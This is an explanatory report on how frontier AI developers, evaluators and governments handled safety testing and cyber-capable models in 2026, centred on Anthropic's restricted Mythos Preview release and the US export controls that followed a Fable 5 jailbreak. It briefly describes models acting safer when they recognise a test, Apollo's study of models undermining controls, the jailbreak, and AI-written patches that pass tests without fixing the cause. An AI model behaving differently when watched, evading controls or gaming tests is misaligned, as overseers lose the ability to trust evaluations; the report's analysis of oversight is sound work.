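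Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have made up much of their shortfall by adopting practices already in use. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, the group of criteria that includes board oversight and openness to outsiders, where the median was 20 per cent and the best practices combined would have earned 75 per cent.

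Most frameworks left it unclear who made the final decision or had a veto. They also used phrases like "may consider" for important actions, such as pausing development. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk, and the median company scored zero on that point.

The scores measure written promises, which a company may break or exceed in practice. One of the evaluators, Siméon Campos, had led the work on the risk management model they used as the standard, so a company could reasonably dispute what an ideal framework should contain. The finding about vague wording would be harder to dispute, because anyone can check the quotations. The scores came out before Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so they do not cover its new rules on outside review or its retreat from the promise to pause.

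### What outside evaluators receive

OpenAI has given outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The company stated in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it gave testers early versions and final candidates of o3, a model it released that year. The testers included the British and American government institutes and three private organisations: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

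METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR has also tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the developers' involvement. Open weights make this kind of testing possible, but only after a model is released.

Evaluators' access varies so much that the phrase "externally tested" tells a reader little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels:

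| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | The minimum, such as which topics it left out of the training data | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Also see some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and retrain the model on their own data | Substantially more, such as how it ran its own tests | A significant jump in capability |
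| 3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal states | Nearly everything relevant, such as full internal test reports | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

At the third level, evaluators can work through a controlled interface or in the company's offices, so the company does not have to hand over the weights.

With little access, evaluators can easily mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. Safety training may make the model refuse a task it can do, and a criminal may later find a way around the refusal. To find out whether the model can do the task, evaluators need either permission to retrain it or a version without safety training. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown little deception.

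Limits on the number of attempts can hide a capability too. Suppose a model writes a working attack in 2 per cent of attempts. An evaluator who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 67 per cent chance (0.98^20) of seeing no success. With 200 attempts, the chance falls below 2 per cent. A criminal with an account can keep trying. Evaluators with access to the model's internal probabilities can estimate how likely an answer is without waiting for the model to produce it.

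Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That is enough time to run existing tests, but usually not to design new ones, repeat those that failed, or build the software that helps a model work through a long attack. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Companies have reasons to be careful about giving outside evaluators deep access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets, work out details of the model's design or reveal how to defeat its safeguards. Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and a long evaluation may delay a launch. The model may also change so much during testing that evaluators assess a version the company never releases. Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and other methods from established industries can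 mostly solve these problems. Their argument is more convincing on leaks than on delay, since a confidentiality agreement cannot shorten an evaluation.

The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it precisely. Charnock and colleagues match the most limited of their three access levels to the code's "best practice", so on their reading a company might sometimes comply by giving evaluators only that level.

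### Evaluators inside the company

Even a thorough test of a finished model comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. In September 2026, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

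The programme that followed in November was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first participants. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.

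Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

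Apollo won the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can tell whether an assessment that found no problems missed important areas. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Software vendors ask for the same under coordinated disclosure.

The assessors supply evidence, but OpenAI still decides whether to launch a model. An assessor who thinks a model is too dangerous can warn the company and later the public, but has no vote on the decision and no right to delay the launch.

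### Government testers

Britain created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon set up its own within NIST. In 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that Altman had pledged to give the American institute early access to OpenAI's next major model. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that covered testing before and after release.

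Government testers can draw on secret intelligence and do not depend on the companies for income. Their findings have changed products. In 2025 the American institute found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used the flaws to take over the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

Both institutes needed a company's agreement to test its models, so the company could refuse, allow only a few days for testing, or launch before the institutes had finished. Neither institute could stop a release, and in these years governments took part in release decisions mainly as well-informed advisers.

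### Researchers whom no company invited

Independent researchers often find flaws in a model after its release, but companies' terms of use have commonly banned methods this work requires, such as trying to defeat safeguards. Researchers who used them could lose their accounts or be sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven developers and proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend accounts for such research, and researchers could appeal suspensions to an independent reviewer.

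Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support, but companies adopted only parts of the idea. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to research on model safety, although which work this covered remained unclear. Cohere exempted stress-testing from its ban but gave no explicit legal assurance. A company's promise binds only that company, so it cannot protect a researcher from a prosecutor.

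In 2025, Longpre and a larger group went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposing a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a shared centre to pass reports on. The centre matters because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Some companies, including Anthropic, already pay bounties for certain reports. Payment attracts skilled people, but each company chooses which flaws qualify. Anthropic also wants its own testers to become better at defeating its safeguards than all its bounty participants combined.

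### What European and Californian law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following the code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or they have searched and found nobody qualified. They publish summaries of these documents only where needed to manage the risks, so the regulator may see much more than the public.

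The Act allows the European Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with enforcement due to begin in August 2026. This gives a government body a real say in the decision, though mostly after release, because it does not license each launch.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more weight on publication. Large developers must publish their frameworks, including how they handle models in internal use, and a report with each new frontier model. The report must state how far outside evaluators took part, but a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that none did. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine may therefore give companies a reason to promise little in their frameworks.

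Employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company has kept its promises. OpenAI's contracts required staff to stay silent and allowed it to take back stock options until it removed those terms in May 2024. Anthropic now promises not to use agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Its employees can report breaches of its policy anonymously, and the company must investigate. Anthropic also shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

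SB 53 makes some of these protections law. A company may not punish employees responsible for managing the gravest risks for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel and tell the person who used it what they are doing about the report. An engineer on another team who finds a problem falls outside this provision and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In Europe, under the code, companies should not retaliate against workers who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities, and the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act.

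These protections work best when a company has made a definite promise. OpenAI's framework makes outside consultation optional, so an employee who learned that the company had consulted no outsiders before a launch would have no breach to report and would need evidence that the model was dangerous.

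## Anthropic chooses who may use Claude Mythos Preview, April and May 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company had no rule of its own to follow when a new model proved unusually good at both. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would not release the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Instead it gave access to organisations it chose, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

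### What the model could do and why Anthropic withheld it

Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of flaws that the software's own developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The announcement described three cases that developers had since repaired:

- OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it.
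- FFmpeg, which countless other programs use to process video, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
- The Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, had several flaws that the model combined to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

Without human steering, the model found nearly all the flaws that Anthropic described in detail and wrote many of the attacks. For flaws that nobody had repaired yet, the company published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the details. A hash doesn't reveal the details to attackers, but once the details are public, anyone can recompute it and check that Anthropic had them in April.

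Outside testers also found the model exceptional. Anthropic reported on 22 May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

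In the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic said it was withholding general access because of this jump in capabilities. It expected other developers to match the model before long, including some who would not be careful. Until then, defenders would repair the most important software, while Anthropic developed safeguards and tested them first on a less dangerous model. The company still hoped to release models this capable later.

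*Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, compared the decision with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI acted out of general caution, without knowing what people would do with the model. Anthropic specifically feared that anyone with a credit card could obtain working attacks on nearly all the world's software. Nobody can test how much damage a general release of Mythos would have done, but the evidence of danger was far better than for GPT-2.

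### Project Glasswing's partners and terms

Anthropic named eleven partners. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services run large cloud services, NVIDIA and Broadcom design chips, and Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell network or security products. The others were Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement.

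Partners were to use the model for defence, which included searching their own code for flaws and staging attacks on their own systems. They could also scan open-source software. Anthropic asked them to share what they learned "to the extent they're able", so each partner could decide how much to tell the others.

The company promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source organisations that would help volunteers deal with the results: $2.5 million to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. They could use it through Anthropic or through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so three of the founding partners also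 had a commercial interest in the model's use.

Little is known about how Anthropic picked the first partners. Anthropic said in its announcement that many others depend on each partner's software, but it did not describe a selection procedure or name anyone outside the company who had approved the list. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme. Other organisations had no published way to apply and, according to Axios, spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic.

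The criteria became somewhat clearer on 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. The additions filled gaps in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. To qualify, an organisation had to have code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and it had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic had first spent several weeks working with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It consulted these groups in some form, but did not report what any of them had asked for or whether it had turned anyone down.

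Anthropic also controlled when access would widen. In the same statement, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it announced Fable 5. Outsiders knew the company's condition for wider access but could not tell how close Anthropic was to meeting it.

In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be best placed to run such work in the medium term. Stanford researchers had earlier proposed that a neutral board choose a model's early users. Anthropic chose its first partners without waiting for such a body.

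### The theory of differential access

Ten months before Glasswing, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) had set out a theory that fits it closely. The theory starts from a complaint about developers, who tend to ask how criminals could misuse a capability and then restrict it for everyone. Attackers may still get something similar by using open models, stealing a closed one or building their own. Defenders who obeyed the restriction would then face attackers with better tools. Differential access means arranging who gets a capability so that defenders have the advantage. It comes in three forms, which get stricter as the risk rises:

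| Approach | Risk of the capability | Who gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower | Everyone, or many defenders with active encouragement | Early access and subsidies for firms that protect essential services |
| Manage access | Medium | Defenders who pass checks, under monitoring | Attack-writing tools for many vetted researchers, or new models for a small group of key defenders |
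| Deny by default | Higher | Very few users | The owner keeps the model and runs test attacks for other organisations |

To choose among them, a developer first assesses the model's capabilities and its own goals, such as reducing flaws in widely used software. It then considers how well possible users can use the capability securely and how much other people depend on them. A cybersecurity company or a major software supplier does well on both criteria, while a small business does badly and may get no direct access under the middle approach.

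Glasswing combined the last two approaches. The public had no access, but a small group of key defenders could use the model on their own systems. Anthropic later added versions of the other examples. Its verification programme gives vetted researchers fewer restrictions. In October 2026 it also began scanning open-source projects on request, so maintainers could benefit from a strong model without access to it.

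The theory gives a good reason to favour large suppliers, since one repair to Windows protects everyone who installs it. It is much less helpful for deciding who should choose. *Asymmetry by Design* mainly offers developers a procedure for ranking defenders. No such procedure can settle whether a hospital matters more than a payment system, because that is a value judgement.

### OpenAI checks applicants

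OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, vets researchers and organisations that apply. Axios reported that by June, those who passed could use a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails to look for flaws, study malicious software and work out how programs operate when their source code is unavailable.

OpenAI had criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos Preview, but on 30 April it restricted its own cybersecurity model to verified defenders. AppSec Santa (2026), a security blog, quoted a TechCrunch headline mocking the reversal. The restriction suggests that the companies disagreed more about how to select users than about whether to limit access.

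An application system is fairer in one respect, because a defender does not need to be famous or know someone at the company. It also uses what applicants know about their own work. Anthropic could hardly list every important defender by itself, and it conceded in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

A developer learns little about what people will do later by checking their identity, and someone else can steal a verified person's account. The developer can look closely at how each of fifty chosen partners protects its systems, but it cannot do that for hundreds of thousands. Application systems therefore suit models whose misuse the developer can detect and stop in time.

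Anthropic eventually adopted both methods. It started its Cyber Verification Program in April for its less powerful models. The writer at AppSec Santa described having a request blocked in the morning and being approved that afternoon. On 6 October Anthropic extended the programme to its newest Mythos model and moved the Glasswing partners into the programme's top tier. Anthropic offers the programme only to paying customers, which probably matters little to a bank but may deter a volunteer.

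### Objections to Anthropic's choices

The broadest objection is that a private company was deciding who could defend themselves. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers". A security company's success had depended on its staff, data and equipment, but now also depended on whether an AI developer would let it use the best model. Several of Glasswing's partners sell security products, so Anthropic's choices could affect competition in their market. Anthropic also sells in that market, and launched its own code-scanning product, Claude Security, while the programme was running.

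Anthropic's defenders can reply that somebody had to choose quickly and no public body was ready to. The company had also built the model, so it would have had the same power if it had told nobody. As thezvi pointed out, it could in theory have used the attacks itself. This is a good defence of what Anthropic did in April, but it weakens with each later round of admissions, since by June the company had had two months to publish its criteria or let someone else check its choices.

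A second objection is that the arrangement favoured large vendors over small maintainers. Apple and Microsoft can assign staff to read the model's findings, but many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers, who were already struggling. In April, Jeremy Stanley wrote on an open-source security mailing list of "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using AI. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes his complaint in a reply.

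The Linux Foundation was a founding partner in Glasswing, and Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. But most maintainers had someone else run the model on their code and send them the results. Some told Anthropic they needed more time to design patches and asked it to slow down. Anthropic also sent unchecked findings to some projects that requested them. Maintainers therefore had some influence over how reports reached them, but hardly any over how the programme worked.

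The third objection comes from defenders outside the countries that Anthropic considered first. All eleven named partners have their headquarters in the United States. In April Anthropic said that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, and in May it planned to expand the programme with the help of "US and allied governments". Many countries are neither American allies nor the adversaries Anthropic had in mind. The governments of Kenya and Indonesia had no part in the discussions about access, and nobody at Anthropic had the job of representing a bank in Nairobi or a health ministry in Jakarta.

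Even after the June expansion, the partners came from somewhat more than 15 countries, compared with 54 countries in Africa alone. The announcement did not list the partners' countries. Anthropic replied in effect that most of the new partners provide infrastructure to many other countries, and that it planned to extend its reach much further.

Poorer countries benefit when a partner repairs software that they also use. A Kenyan server that installs the Linux patch is as safe from those flaws as an American one. But partners have no reason to scan a tax system written for one African government, and organisations with few technical staff often install patches late. Foreign partners also depended on the US government, which restricted access in June. The objection is therefore strongest for software that only one country uses, where a local defender with access would be most likely to find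 flaws.

### The case for a small circle

Supporters of restricted access often argue that any delay helps defenders, because it gives them more time to make repairs before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

The delay helps only to the extent that people can use it to repair software, however. Anthropic reported that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. By 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, it had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws and knew of patches for 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. The 75 patches are a real benefit, and some maintainers may have patched other flaws without telling anyone. But for the unreported flaws, part of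 the delay was passing before the people who could repair the code knew about them.

Another argument for limiting access to a small group, which OpenAI's researchers had already made about GPT-2, is that a larger group would leak. Glasswing reduced this risk by giving partners access to a hosted model instead of its weights, so a thief with a stolen login could misuse the model only until Anthropic noticed and closed the account. A leaked list of unpatched flaws would be harder to contain, because nobody could take the information back.

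The risk of leaks justifies Anthropic's security requirements, but it does not show that fifty was the right number of organisations. The risk probably depends more on how many people can log in, and how well they guard what they find, than on how many organisations have access. A large company has thousands of employees and contractors, any of whom might be careless, while a maintainer working alone has one account to protect.

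### What happened to the flaws

Glasswing's clearest results came from partners searching their own code. By 22 May most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, more than 10,000 in total. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Palo Alto Networks included more than five times the usual number of patches in its latest release. Anthropic collected these reports from partners who had good reason to stay on friendly terms with it, but Mosk's independent comparison with Chinese firms suggests similar results.

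Outsiders can follow the open-source work in more detail, because Anthropic keeps a public count. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by its models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
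| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of them may be false alarms. It had also not yet reported many confirmed flaws, because it lacked the staff.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company, reviewed Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and found only 217 marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without a recorded fix. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates to its total but only 15 fixes to the ledger.

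In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the two sets of figures and explained most of the difference. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never answered the report, while the 217 includes only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Neither figure includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products. The 217 is therefore a poor measure of everything Glasswing achieved. Cornelißen also noted that VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and ended its article by advertising its products, but this does not make its count wrong.

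Maintainers had patched only about 12 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, up from 6 per cent (97 of 1,596) in May. The rest had no known patch, and a released patch protects only the people who install it.

One reason may be that many reports were not worth a maintainer's time. Outside firms confirmed about 94 per cent of the findings they checked, but they checked only a sixth of the total, and their figure includes real bugs that had already been reported or that the maintainer was unlikely to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool that many other programs use, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 made public, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor, and nine were still waiting. One project cannot represent all 680, and curl's code may be unusually well tested, but a volunteer still has to spend time disproving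 each false alarm.

VulnCheck also thought the danger had been exaggerated, because it knew of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credited to Anthropic. But attacks could also be rare because maintainers repaired the flaws before criminals learned of them, as Anthropic had hoped, so the figure is weak evidence for either explanation.

The rise in duplicates is more informative. The ledger listed two duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 two months later. Some of the rise may be due to Anthropic updating its records in large batches. But VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover it first. If honest researchers without access to Glasswing were finding the same flaws, attackers could probably find some of them too. That weakens the case for limiting access to a small group for long and makes the unreported flaws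 more worrying.

### Whether the right people had access

Most of this evidence suggests that access to a stronger model was not what open-source maintainers needed most. Anthropic reported in May that customers using Claude Security with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It explained that these businesses were repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually needed volunteers. Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were, so the comparison is rough. Even so, businesses with the staff and authority to change their code seem to have made more repairs with the weaker model than overworked maintainers made from the stronger model's findings.

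On that view, the large vendors were a sensible first choice because they could act on what they found. There is much less evidence about who else should have joined them. Nobody ran a similar trial in which small maintainers, or defenders in countries without a partner, used Mythos Preview themselves, so none of the counts include their flaws.

Giving maintainers a model that also writes patches would not fully solve their problem. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 under the two companies' vetted-access programmes. They asked the models to repair six serious and complicated flaws, and counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. Few patches passed. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added code that passed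 the tests without fixing the cause. Six difficult cases at one security company are a small sample, and neither model was Mythos Preview, but the results suggest that maintainers still need skilled people to review AI-written patches.

Anthropic gradually moved its support in this direction. In June it said it would shift its focus from finding flaws to getting them fixed, and it later created a fund of credits for groups that help maintainers. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced the free scanning service in October and said that human checking was still the bottleneck. Projects that join receive findings without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and that new projects do not usually qualify. Maintainers with the least time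 are therefore the least likely to benefit.

In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also cut the time maintainers have before the company publishes a flaw, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers can now find the same flaws quickly, and users may need the warning. But a volunteer who could not finish a patch in 90 days is unlikely to finish it in 30. Like Google in its dispute with Microsoft, Anthropic both found the flaws and set the deadline.

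## The US government restricts access and security practitioners object, June to August 2026

For eight weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic largely decided who could use the model, though it discussed its partners with US officials. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 offered the government a regular role in such decisions. Ten days later, the Trump administration took a much larger role than the order provided for.

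### What the executive order set up

The order told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to design classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before applying the threshold. The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to submit their models.

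Many news reports said the government could have a covered model for up to 30 days before public release. In the Federal Register text, that period comes before "other trusted partners" receive the model, so officials would see it before companies like those in Project Glasswing. The order also states that it creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

Officials had argued for weeks about how strict and compulsory the scheme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The resulting scheme was voluntary and fairly mild. It let agencies share test results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but reserved no role for independent security practitioners or the public.

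The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer stayed out, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or the review was too short. The scheme could also collect sensitive details about many models in federal computer systems, making them more attractive to hackers.

### Fable 5 goes offline

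Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. The Pentagon had wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using its models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also describes a quarrel over Glasswing. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 launched.

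On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its deployment, according to a person close to the company quoted by the Miami Herald.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested that he tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) noted that Bessent did not directly oversee AI testing.

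The next day officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. They had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreign nationals abroad, in the US and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

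Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to a new letter. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Fable 5 stayed offline, so for a few days customers could use the model with fewer safeguards but not the one with more. This made some sense, because officials knew who would be using Mythos 5.

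Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach people who should not have them (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

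### The government's case

Officials had a better case for acting quickly than many critics acknowledged. Anthropic had been saying for two months that a model like Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. Fable 5 was such a model with safeguards, so if the safeguards failed, anyone with an account might get the capabilities the company had withheld. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had little to gain from stopping the product. A senior official also told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the model's full cyber abilities. Officials could undo a mistaken shutdown within days, unlike an attack.

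IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act. A source close to the company denied this to Fox Business, saying that the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another worry, that a group in China might use access to Mythos to copy it.

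Even so, the directive was poorly suited to the danger. It restricted only foreigners, but a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. And Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls covering a company's foreign staff may shut out some of the researchers it needs to repair the safeguards.

Later evidence also weakened the government's case. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws in Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate an attack on one flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, so the results need some caution. It added that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both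 were extremely strong. If Anthropic's account is right, a pause of a few days to check Amazon's report was reasonable, but nearly three weeks was not.

Few people inside the government had a say either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the directive had not gone through interagency review. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but the bureau did not need their approval for this kind of letter, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the risk itself.

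### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule that lets it require a single company, by letter, to get a licence (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comments that helped practitioners change the department's draft rule on intrusion software in 2015.

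The best legal argument for the directive is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use product they exist for. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out this view. The difficulty is deciding what Anthropic exported. Rozenshtein considered three answers:

- **The weights.** They are plainly technology, but they never leave Anthropic's computers when a customer uses the model.
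- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technical information. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if the safeguards could not be trusted to block them.
- **Any use of the model.** Officials have not traditionally treated foreign use of online software as an export, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to some remote access.

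Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and who would decide when access could resume. A developer would need these answers to know whether its next model was at risk of restriction.

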